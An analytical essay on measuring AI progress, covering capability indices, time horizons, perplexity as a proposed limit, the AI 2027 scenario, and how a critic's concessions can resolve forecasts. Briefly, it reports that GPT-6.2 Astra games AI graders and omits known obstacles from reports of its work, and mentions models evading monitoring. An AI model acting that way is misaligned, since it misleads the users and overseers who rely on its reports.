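Epoch AI tries to escape saturation by combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams in which different students answer different questions. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains in a summary of Anthropic's version, it puts models and benchmarks on the same scale and can estimate a model's score from any subset of the tests. In its simplest form:

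Log-odds of the model's score on a benchmark = slope × (model's ability − benchmark's difficulty)

A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published scores. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 140. A model with an ability of 140 should get 50% on it, and one with an ability of 150 should get 73%. When two models both score near 100%, a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 170 can be used to compare them, provided enough models have been tested on both benchmarks to put their difficulties on the same scale.

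Scores on Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* are meaningful only in comparison with each other. Leading models gain about as much in an average year as the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so a forecaster could define "significantly better" as a gain of that size. But the pace has changed: Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's measure of task length also sped up, but by a smaller amount, 40%, and in October 2024.

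A single score is also less precise than it looks. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so a rival two points ahead might not be better. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. If one model is strong at mathematics and weak at following instructions, and another is the reverse, the index can give them the same score. That score would correctly describe their average ability, but it wouldn't help someone choose between them.

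### Time horizons

METR reports its time horizon in minutes or hours, which are easy to understand. It estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, then finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

The choice between a 50% and an 80% success threshold can change which model is ahead. Suppose model A has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and loses 0.6 in log-odds each time the task length doubles. Its 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours. Model B has a 50% horizon of 10 hours but loses 1.2 per doubling, because it rarely fails on short tasks and its success rate drops quickly on longer ones. Its 80% horizon is about 4.5 hours. B is therefore better for someone who needs the results to be right, although A is better for someone who can discard half of them.

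To place the crossing point accurately, METR needs tasks so long that the model fails many of them. It has few such tasks because they are expensive to write and a skilled person has to spend days completing each one. If a model like A passes seven of the ten longest tasks, the standard error of that success rate is about 14 percentage points, enough to shift a horizon estimated from those tasks by a factor of about two. The measure is therefore least precise for the newest and strongest models, which are the ones people bet on.

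METR's choice of tasks also affects the trend. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, partly because METR's revised measurements showed a faster trend. They still considered the horizon the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, argues that long tasks, such as machine-learning projects that take hours, also require more specialised knowledge than short ones, such as web searches that take minutes. A rising horizon may therefore reflect greater expertise as much as greater persistence.

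Another option is to measure uplift, which is how much faster people work with AI than without it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead prefer this measure in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to fully automated coding. But estimates of uplift vary widely. A METR study found that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as fast, which is probably too high.

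### Perplexity, and the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, before any later training teaches it to use that ability. To calculate it, take the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next:

Perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

A model that always gave the true next token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that Kaplan and colleagues plotted in their scaling laws. Perplexity has no pass mark, and measuring it doesn't require anyone to write hard questions, so it keeps falling smoothly after ordinary benchmarks have saturated.

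On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that a model's intelligence comes from training a predictor on a huge amount of data, and that other techniques mostly harness that intelligence. He published figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and suggested that labs agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which no lab would cross until it could monitor its models well enough.

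The Chinese news report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. According to the report, models developed transformative abilities in hacking and advanced mathematics below 0.8, and at about 0.76 they began solving one long-standing open problem after another. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but cannot say which. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

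The size of a gain in perplexity also depends on the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows this minimum. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove almost half of the avoidable loss if the minimum were 0.60, but only about a quarter if it were 0.30.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own curve and called loss "an excellent research tool". But he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) summarises:

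- Loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and a lower score, 137 against 149.
- A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, and so avoid the limit at almost no cost.
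- A limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to recent incidents in which models misbehaved.

Kaplan would also track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Most forecasts are about the finished model's capabilities.

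Kaplan's first objection is decisive for judging a clear advance. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly equal loss, so a criterion based on loss would miss the 22-point difference between them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that OpenAI's perplexity figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A forecast judged on perplexity would have resolved as showing almost no progress, although OpenAI's models went from struggling with school competition problems to winning an Olympiad gold medal in that period.

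Even with this objection, perplexity has some value as one measure among several. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that downloadable models with the same perplexity improve on Epoch AI's index about half as fast as the best downloadable models do overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Perplexity would account for roughly the other half, although Ivanov was unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' private models.

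Comparisons between companies are harder still, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 200 on the same passage, so they predict it equally well. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the companies would also have to test on the same text.

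*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves mathematically that low perplexity doesn't guarantee right answers. For example, on ten questions with two options each, one model gives the right answer a probability of 99% nine times and 0.1% once, while another gives it 70% seven times and 30% three times. The first model gets nine right and the second gets seven, but the second has the lower perplexity (1.84 against 2.01) because the first was so confident in its one wrong answer.

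### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

Combining several measures raises the question of how to average them. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might progress to superhuman ability and gave dozens of figures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario by the pace of progress. If something predicted to take two months took four, the pace was 0.5. In the scenario, the leading company reached a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached it in October. Counting from April, that took six months instead of two, a pace of about a third.

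Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to group the predictions into categories and combine the results, which put progress at 58% to 66% of the forecast pace, depending on the method. When they gave every prediction equal weight, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The two approaches can differ when some categories contain more predictions than others. If six predictions about revenue are exactly on pace and two about benchmarks are at 0.4 of the forecast pace, the average over predictions is 0.85 and the average over categories is 0.70. Six related revenue figures probably contain little more information than one or two, which favours grouping. But grouping gives a category with a single doubtful prediction as much weight as one with six good ones.

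Even a single measure could produce two grades, depending on which version of the forecast it was compared with. METR's 80% horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as the central path in the forecasters' model, but 0.66 times as fast as the line on their published graph, which contained an error.

Lifland and Kokotajlo have since raised their estimate, to about 75% in July 2026, and the August update by Lifland and colleagues put it between 70% and 90%. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. By that measure, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. A bet on whether the world was "keeping up with AI 2027" could therefore have gone either way in November 2026.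 "Ahead" is the less certain answer because the range in METR's estimate is wide.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and uneven progress

A model can also improve in some ways while getting worse in others. Mowshowitz judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". It could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted. It was also very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly, which is not always what the user asked for.

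| What people measured | GPT-6.2 Astra's result |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100%, the first perfect score |
| Ember-0, a robotics benchmark | 41%; the previous best was 20% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Level with Fable |
| AI self-improvement, by OpenAI's own risk thresholds | The first model OpenAI has released that reaches "High" |
| OpenAI's tests of high-level biological risk | Slightly lower scores than before |
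| Honest reports of its work | Omits known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra |

The last three results come from OpenAI's safety report, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Early users were harsher. 新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026) reports that the developer Theo Browne called Astra OpenAI's worst model release ever and that Matt Shumer, another early tester, found it basically unusable. Browne still praised its code quality, occasional brilliant solutions and ability to find problems that other models miss. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had more work to do to make the new models pleasant to use.

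These complaints come from a few vocal people, and some complaints may fade as users learn to instruct the model. But Mowshowitz tests every major release and had no obvious reason to dislike this one. In *AI #197*, he repeated that it "took steps back on many forms of usefulness" and said he still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5 (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Whether such a model is better depends on the work. Suppose an old model succeeds at 40% of hard, fully specified problems and 90% of loosely worded everyday requests, while the new one succeeds at 70% and 80%. If a share w of someone's work consists of hard problems, their success rates are:

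Old model: 0.40w + 0.90(1 − w) = 0.90 − 0.50w

New model: 0.70w + 0.80(1 − w) = 0.80 − 0.10w

The new model is better for anyone with w above 25% and worse for everyone else. A mathematician and an office manager could therefore disagree about which model is better and both be right. Anyone who builds an index that ranks the two models chooses a w for its users, usually without saying so.

### Many small gains and a change in kind

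In their 2022 argument, Marcus agreed that GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 but denied that the improvement was qualitative. Alexander thought steady gains might eventually produce the world models that Marcus thought were missing.

Simple arithmetic supports part of Alexander's view. If a task has several steps and a single mistake ruins it, small gains in accuracy per step can turn a useless model into a dependable one.

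| Accuracy at each step | Chance of getting 10 steps right | Chance of getting 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An ability that improves steadily when measured on single steps would seem to appear suddenly when tested only on 100-step tasks. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) argued that many of language models' supposedly sudden abilities are illusions created by this kind of all-or-nothing marking. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that smooth curves hide what matters. GPT-3's loss followed the expected trend, but its abilities still shocked people who had dismissed scaling. Loss can improve smoothly even when a model's new abilities are surprising, and a user who needs the 100-step task is right to care more about the abilities.

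But Marcus's claim was about how the models work, which the table does not test. A model might reach 99.9% by matching patterns extremely well. No score can rule that out, so "no qualitative change" is unfalsifiable unless someone specifies what observable behavior would count as a qualitative change. One option is an ability that the old model lacked entirely. By that test the change since 2022 is qualitative, because GPT-3 could not have solved an open problem in mathematics no matter how many times it tried. Another option is a change in the kind of mistakes a model makes. Davis and Marcus themselves noticed in 2022 that the newer GPT-3 made subtler errors than the old one. But if models got most other pictures right and still drew wheels on a wheelless bicycle, Marcus could reasonably answer that the underlying method had stayed the same.

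### A criterion for "clear advance"

A forecast could deal with most of these problems by comparing two named models directly on new tasks, then asking users which they prefer.

| Clause | Rule |
|---|---|
| Old model | The public model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index when both sides sign |
| New model | Any one model that the public can use by the deadline, named by the believer |
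| Tasks | Five areas of work, two chosen by each side and one by the resolver; 200 new tasks in each, of kinds on which the old model scored 30% to 70% in a trial |
| Cost | The same spending limit per task for both models, at the prices on the day |
| Size of the gain | An average of at least 0.7 in log-odds across the five areas |
| Setbacks | No area falls by more than 0.4 in log-odds |
| Usefulness | 400 people each give both models one request from their own work, without knowing which is which; at least 60% prefer the new model |
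| Timing | Both models take the test in the same week; if the old one is no longer available, the next best from the signing date replaces it |

A gain of 0.7 in log-odds roughly doubles the odds of success, which would raise a model's success rate from 50% to 67%. With 200 tasks in an area, the standard error of a change in log-odds is about 0.2, so a fall of 0.4 is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error of the average change over five areas is about 0.09. A model with no true gain would therefore almost never reach the 0.7 threshold, one with a true gain of exactly 0.7 would reach it about half the time, and one with a true gain of 0.9 would reach it about 98% of the time.

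The range of 30% to 70% avoids saturation at the top and noise at the bottom. Each side chooses two areas so that neither can pick only tasks that suit its case. The user comparison is meant for models like GPT-6.2 Astra, which might well show a large gain over its predecessor on the 1,000 tasks but lose among the 400 users. The forecast would then resolve no, and a mathematician who relied on the model could fairly complain.

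The criterion excludes tasks on which the old model scored near zero, so it does not count abilities that model lacked. Solving 300 open problems would not improve a model's result, and measuring such an advance requires a separate question that names the ability. The criterion also doesn't cover projects that last weeks, which would cost too much to repeat 200 times. And 400 people judging one answer each may prefer a confident report that leaves out a known obstacle, because they can't tell that it is missing.

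## A critic's admission as the resolution criterion

A test with 1,000 new tasks and 400 users would be expensive, and the two sides would first have to agree on every clause. Resolving Alexander's 97% forecast requires only Marcus's opinion. The forecast comes true if, before 2030, someone releases a language model based on deep learning that Marcus admits is "significantly better than the current state of the art".

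### What the device achieves

The losing side of a forecast often blames the judge, as some Manifold traders did when Chen rejected the llama's bell. Blaming the judge is difficult when he is Marcus, the best-known sceptic. If he says a model is significantly better, other sceptics can hardly accuse him of favouring AI companies, and believers will almost always have reached the same conclusion already.

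Relying on Marcus's admission also avoids having to define "better". If Alexander had named a benchmark in 2022, models might have saturated it within three years, as they did MMLU. Marcus can consider abilities that nobody thought to test in 2022. He also writes about most major releases, so evidence accumulates without anyone organising a test.

But Alexander applied this criterion to a point Marcus barely disputed. In the same post, Alexander noted that Marcus already thought each GPT was better than the last and seemed to expect this to continue for a while. In an interview with the World Science Festival, Marcus said it was "always obvious" that more data would improve these models. He even described his reaction to GPT-4 before it came out. In 2025, Marcus predicted in *What to expect when you're expecting* that GPT-5 would be "the shiniest so far" but not necessarily a critical step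 towards AI that people can trust. He then said he had taken almost every word from his Christmas Day 2022 essay about GPT-4 and changed the number.

### What the critic controls

A forecast of this kind depends partly on what happens to the critic. Marcus could fall ill, change careers or stop commenting on new models. If he had a 1% chance of stopping each year, the chance that he would have stopped by 2030 would be about 7%, more than the 3% chance Alexander gave to being wrong for any reason. A 97% forecast therefore makes sense only if Alexander expected the admission to come early.

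Marcus can also influence the resolution through his choice of words, because he read the forecast in 2022 and knows which phrase would fulfil it. Nothing suggests that he has avoided the phrase, and he had no money at stake, but a critic who stood to lose $100,000 might write "somewhat improved" instead to avoid losing the money.

Even a frank critic can give a mixed verdict. Marcus began his March 2023 essay on GPT-4 with "GPT-4 is amazing, and GPT-4 is a failure." A resolver could support either answer by quoting half of that sentence.

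A critic also needs access to the model. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Marcus complained that enthusiasts had tried it in advance and sceptics had not. He relied on other people's reports and called his own view "VERY tentative".

Prediction markets give a rough idea of how much the probability of an event can differ from the probability that a critic will admit it happened. In September 2025, a page for Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* listed a 42% chance of AGI before 2029 and a 19% chance that Marcus would state before 2030 that AGI had been achieved. If Marcus would never say so falsely, these figures imply that, if AGI arrived before 2029, there would be at most a 45% chance (0.19 / 0.42) that he would acknowledge it before 2030. The two questions may define AGI differently, so the calculation is approximate. A third market gave a 4% chance that he would become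 "AGI-pilled" during 2025, a question almost entirely about his opinions rather than AI.

The creator of the main Manifold market refused to let Marcus judge his own forecasts for 2029, because his verdicts on his 2024 forecasts had been "somewhat debatable". The creator chose "general consensus" instead, admitted that this was not well defined and promised not to bet. Rejecting Marcus as a judge there is consistent with accepting him for Alexander's forecast, because he has a reason to be generous when he marks his own predictions and strict when he decides whether language models have improved.

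### Marcus's statements on successive models

In June 2022, Marcus wrote that GPT-3 was "genuinely better than GPT-2" but that there had been "zero qualitative change". He said that InstructGPT, the newer version of GPT-3 that Alexander had tested, was "maybe (but maybe not)" better than the original.

GPT-4 came out nine months later. In *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures*, Marcus called it "clearly better than GPT-3 and 3.5", though only quantitatively. He praised its results on standardised tests but said it had solved none of the core problems of truthfulness and reliability. OpenAI's report, part of which Marcus reproduced, described a "Transformer-style model" trained to predict the next token, so GPT-4 counts as a language model based on deep learning.

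Marcus was harder on GPT-5 in August 2025. In *GPT-5 hot take*, he saw "good progress on many fronts" but no giant leap. Within days, in *GPT-5*, he described the model as "barely better" than xAI's month-old Grok 4, and worse on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. In about an hour of his own testing, GPT-5 got several of his first questions right and failed badly only on images.

A month later, Marcus (2025) was more generous about the older models, writing in *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*, an essay for *The New York Times*, that previous GPT generations had made "impressive advancements" over their predecessors. By then, praising GPT-4 helped his argument that scaling had stopped producing such gains with GPT-5. Critics may find it easier to admit an advance once a later model has disappointed them, so an admission can come years after the release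 of the model being praised.

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), Marcus gave that title to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but denied that it was a pure language model or pure deep learning. He described a 3,167-line file in its leaked source code as largely one big set of if-then rules, with 486 branch points. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

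The leak shows that Anthropic wrote rules around its model, but not that those rules caused the improvement, since Marcus did not make a comparison with the same software running an older model. One reader who agreed with him pointed out that OpenAI had checked GPT-3's output with simple string matching. If any hand-written rule makes a product a hybrid, GPT-3 was one too, and hardly any commercial system could fulfil Alexander's forecast.

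Marcus's statements in autumn 2026 follow the same pattern of praise with reservations. He thought Astra looked "pretty impressive" and that reports suggested "a genuine advance", but he did not know how robust its abilities were. On 7 October, he declined to judge the unreleased model behind OpenAI's mathematics papers because "we can tell almost nothing" from the company's first report. On 13 November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) admitted he had been wrong about how long investors would keep AI companies' valuations high, but still considered the systems poor at following instructions. Nine days later, he called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" while crediting much of it to Alpöge and Lean.

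### Whether the forecast has come true

The answer depends partly on whether "current" means June 2022, when Alexander wrote the forecast, or the day the new model comes out.

| System | By Marcus's account, significantly better than the best of June 2022? | By his account, significantly better than the best at its own release? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | Probably, though he compared it only with OpenAI's earlier models |
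| GPT-5 | He did not say, but it seems to follow from his view of GPT-4 | No |
| Claude Code | Yes, but he denies that it is a pure language model | Yes, with the same objection |
| GPT-6 Astra | Very probably | Nearly; he cited other people's reports and called his view tentative |
| Claude, in the Riemann proof | He praised the result without comparing models | He praised the result without comparing models |

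A sentence written in June 2022 is most naturally read as referring to that month, and on that reading the forecast came true in March 2023. The *New York Times* essay mostly removes the objection that a difference can be clear without being significant, since few people would call an insignificant gain an impressive advancement. A smaller doubt remains because Marcus listed Google's PaLM among the current models in 2022 but did not mention it when he compared GPT-4 with its predecessors.

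If "current" means current on the day of release, GPT-4 probably also fulfils the forecast, because GPT-3.5 powered ChatGPT, the best-known system of the time. This case is weaker because Marcus was comparing one company's products. No later model has settled the matter. Marcus explicitly denied that GPT-5 was much better than its newest rival. His remarks on Astra would probably be enough if he repeated them after testing it himself.

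Marcus cannot have taken "significantly" to require a qualitative advance, because in 2022 he basically agreed with the forecast while expecting no qualitative change from scaling. Someone who insisted on that reading could point out that he had not credited any language model with such an advance by the time of GPT-5, which he said failed "in all the same qualitative ways" as its predecessors.

### Conditions that critics named in advance

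A critic can also say beforehand what would change his mind, which leaves him less room to choose his words later. In June 2022, Marcus wrote that language models without symbolic systems were inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world, and added, "If that ever changes, I can retire."

GPT-6 Astra is the best candidate so far. To complete one ARC-AGI-3 environment, it wrote itself compact notes on the current level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of the mechanisms. Marcus agreed that it "explicitly creates" symbolic models of its surroundings. He took this as vindication because he had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade. Someone who believes in language models could reply that one had learned to build the symbolic models Marcus said it lacked.

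Which of them is right depends on whether OpenAI added symbolic machinery or the network learned to write such notes by itself, and OpenAI has not explained enough to tell. Small puzzle worlds are also very different from the physical and psychological world. The condition therefore remains unmet on the public evidence, but it has no pass mark, date or outside judge, so Marcus would decide whether it had been met. In August 2025 he wrote that his work of explaining the limits of pure scaling was, in many ways, done, because he thought GPT-5 had proved him right.

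Marcus's condition about films is easier to apply. In *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview by Hoffmann, he said he would be "genuinely impressed" by an AI that could follow new films and answer questions about motives, jokes and irony. He complained that models did this far less reliably than the average person, which suggests using the average person's score as the pass mark. His example was the moment in a film when a character says "I see dead people" and the whole audience realises that an assumption it had made is false. Testers could put the same questions to an AI and to people leaving a cinema.

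After GPT-5 came out, Marcus said he would have been impressed by a system that went a week without users finding "boatloads of ridiculous errors". This condition has a time limit, but it gets harder to meet as a model becomes more popular. If people had 100 million conversations with a new model in its first week and only one in a million contained a ridiculous error, users could still post 100 examples.

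A program may also meet a critic's condition without having the ability the critic had in mind. Alexander recalled that in 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat a chess grandmaster could also decide that chess was boring and that it would rather write poetry. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov but could not even play draughts.

People who fear advanced AI have named conditions too. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as writing that the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge "most often named in advance as a warning sign". A checked proof leaves little doubt that the event happened, so people need only argue about what it means.

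### Several critics and a default

A panel reduces the power of any one critic. Suppose each critic would acknowledge a real advance 80% of the time and otherwise refuse or stay silent. When the advance is real, a forecast that depends on one critic would wrongly fail 20% of the time. If it required acknowledgment from at least three of five critics, and they decided independently, it would wrongly fail about 6% of the time.

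Real critics influence one another, so the improvement would be smaller. Davis would add little to a panel that included Marcus, because the two have tested models and written about them together for years. A better panel would combine different objections, with one member who doubts that models understand anything, another who doubts they are useful at work, and a third who distrusts benchmarks.

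The criterion needs a separate rule for critics who don't reply. The two sides could send each critic the names of two models and ask whether the second is significantly better than the first, with a yes or no due within a month. Counting silence as no would let a critic defeat the forecast by not replying, while counting it as yes could let the believer win just because a critic was away. The fairest default is to pass the question to a substitute whom both sides named at the start.

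The deadline for the model should also come before the deadline for the admission. A system released in December 2029 could fulfil Alexander's forecast, but Marcus would have only days to test it. Giving him until June 2030 to make the admission would fix this without changing the forecast's claim about AI.

### Blind comparison by the critic

A critic who doesn't know which model wrote which answer cannot easily favour the older one. Marcus could write 40 prompts, and a neutral person could run each one once on both models. That person would put the answers into the same format and show Marcus each pair in random order. Marcus would have to pick one answer from every pair as the better one, even if the two seemed equal.

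If he had no real preference, each choice would be like tossing a coin. The chance that he would choose the newer model at least 28 times is the number of ways to get 28 or more heads in 40 tosses, divided by the number of possible sequences:

[C(40, 28) + C(40, 29) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.008

C(40, 28) is the number of ways to choose 28 pairs out of 40. Chance alone would produce such a result about 1% of the time.

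That rules out luck fairly well but does not establish a large advantage. If the newer model gave the better answer to only 16 prompts and the other 24 pairs were equal in quality, Marcus would choose it 16 times for its quality and about 12 times by chance, for a total of about 28. Someone who wants "significantly better" to mean more than a detectable difference needs a higher pass mark, such as 34.

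| How often the critic really prefers the newer model | Chance of at least 28 out of 40 | Chance of at least 34 out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | Under 0.001% |
| 60% | 13% | 0.06% |
| 70% | 58% | 2% |
| 80% | 96% | 29% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 90% |

The choice of prompts matters as much as the pass mark. Marcus is good at finding questions that every model gets wrong, and two wrong answers are little evidence of which model is better. Half the prompts could come from him and half from ordinary users, with each half counted separately. If he preferred the newer model on 18 of the 20 ordinary prompts and 10 of his own 20, he could fairly say that it had become more useful without overcoming the weaknesses he looks for.

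The critic might still recognise a model by its style and choose the worse answer on purpose. Publishing all 40 pairs afterwards would discourage this, because readers could see which answers he had rejected.

The instructions should ask which answer is more accurate and useful, since people often like a model for other reasons. Newport reports in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that more than 4,000 ChatGPT users signed a petition for the return of GPT-4o within days of GPT-5's release. Many of them may have missed its manner more than its abilities. According to Mowshowitz, most users also disliked GPT-6.2 Astra despite its intelligence. Forty short answers would also be a poor test of a model whose main strength is working alone for hours.

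The petition also points to the practical difficulty that companies withdraw old models. A forecast that runs for seven years should include a saved copy of the older model's answers. The critic would have to write the prompts when both sides sign, and a neutral person would keep the prompts and answers secret until the test.

A blind test of GPT-5 against Grok 4 would have been useful, because Marcus thought the two models were almost equal and OpenAI was presenting GPT-5 as a major advance. There was little need for a blind test of GPT-4 against the June 2022 version of GPT-3, because he said openly which was better.

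## How much a concession proves

Marcus's statement that GPT-4 was clearly better than GPT-3 was stronger evidence than the same statement from OpenAI would have been, because OpenAI would probably have praised its model however good it was. How much stronger it was depends on how likely Marcus was to say this if it were false, and on whether anyone had chosen him beforehand as the critic to watch.

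### Statements against the speaker's interest

American courts usually exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for declarations against interest. A court can admit such a statement if the speaker is unavailable to testify and a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it, because it threatened their money or property, weakened a legal claim of theirs, or exposed them to a lawsuit or prosecution. A note admitting a debt is a typical example.

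A critic who concedes a point about AI rarely loses money by it but does risk embarrassment. The federal hearsay exception for statements against interest doesn't cover that risk, while California's version includes the risk of ridicule or social disgrace. The reasoning is much the same for embarrassment as for financial loss, since people don't often invent things that hurt them.

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested how readers respond to statements against the speaker's own interest. A career criminal who argued for more lenient courts in a newspaper interview persuaded hardly anyone, but when he argued for stricter courts he was about as persuasive as a respected official making the same argument. In 2017 the political scientist Adam Berinsky found something similar with the rumour that Barack Obama's health-care law would set up "death panels".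 A correction worked best when it came from a Republican, whose party opposed the law.

These experiments show that people find such statements persuasive, not that the statements are usually true. It can also be hard to tell whether a statement goes against the speaker's interest. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) quotes the filing for Anthropic's sale of shares, in which the company warned that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI progress. Admitting this might bring Anthropic unwelcome scrutiny, but it also signals to investors that the product works extremely well.

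### Weighing a yes or a no

Suppose a critic would concede with probability 0.4 if a model really had some ability and 0.05 if it did not. A concession then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.05 = 8. An enthusiast who would say yes with probability 0.95 if the ability were real and 0.6 if it were not has a ratio of only 0.95 / 0.6, or about 1.6. For an onlooker who starts at 50%, the results are:

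| Speaker | After a yes | After no such statement |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | 89% | 39% |
| Enthusiast | 61% | 11% |

The enthusiast's failure to say yes has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.4, or one eighth, so it lowers the onlooker's confidence as much as the critic's concession raises it. Alexander's retraction of his 2022 victory claim is an example. He wanted the pictures to pass, so his agreement to wait was stronger evidence that they had failed than a sceptic's complaint would have been.

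A critic's reputation for harshness doesn't determine how strong the evidence from a concession is. A critic who concedes 5% of the time when the ability is real and 0.1% of the time when it isn't is 50 times as likely to concede when it is real, but will rarely concede at all. Because Marcus had expected GPT-4 to be better than GPT-3, his admission that it was better told people little about whether the improvement was modest or very large.

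The starting probability matters too. If an onlooker gives a claim a 5% chance of being true, a concession with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises that to only about 30%.

### Searching for a critic who has conceded

Now suppose that 50 critics of the first kind independently judge a model that does not have the ability. The chance that at least one concedes anyway is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

At least one critic is practically certain to concede if the ability is real, but there is also a 92% chance of this if it is not. News that a critic has conceded therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.92, or about 1.08, and raises an onlooker's probability that the ability is real from 50% to 52%. The same concession would have raised it to 89% if the onlooker had named that critic beforehand.

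Most published changes of mind reach readers because journalists and bloggers look for people who have changed their minds and leave out those who haven't. Alexander avoided this problem by naming Marcus in 2022. Barnett's bet had also put him on record before he explained what he had got wrong.

A full count would be much more informative than a single example. Each concession multiplies the odds by 8, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.6 / 0.95, or about 0.63. With 9 concessions and 41 refusals, the two effects almost cancel. Ten concessions out of 50 would multiply the odds by about 11, but eight would multiply them by only 0.07. A report that eight leading critics had changed their minds could therefore be evidence against the ability, if the other 42 had looked at the same model and were unmoved. Nobody should use these exact figures, because real critics influence one another and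 many never comment, but an estimate should always account for the number who did not concede.

### Changes of mind in 2025 and 2026

Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and co-founder of OpenAI, dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and thought they would take another decade to work. According to Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he tried some new coding agents two months later and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Karpathy conceded that agents had become very useful for programming, based on his own use of them in work he knows extremely well.

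He had doubted agents, but not the general approach. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as calling the remaining problems on the way to AGI "tractable" and about a decade from being solved. His December remarks did not withdraw that estimate, so they are good evidence about coding agents but weak evidence about AGI. Nobody had named him in advance either, but the selection problem matters less here because tens of thousands of programmers were reporting the same thing that month after using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and anyone who doubted them could try the model themselves.

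The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed a forecast, which is harder to check. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

He gave several kinds of evidence:

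- AI had gone from struggling with school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.
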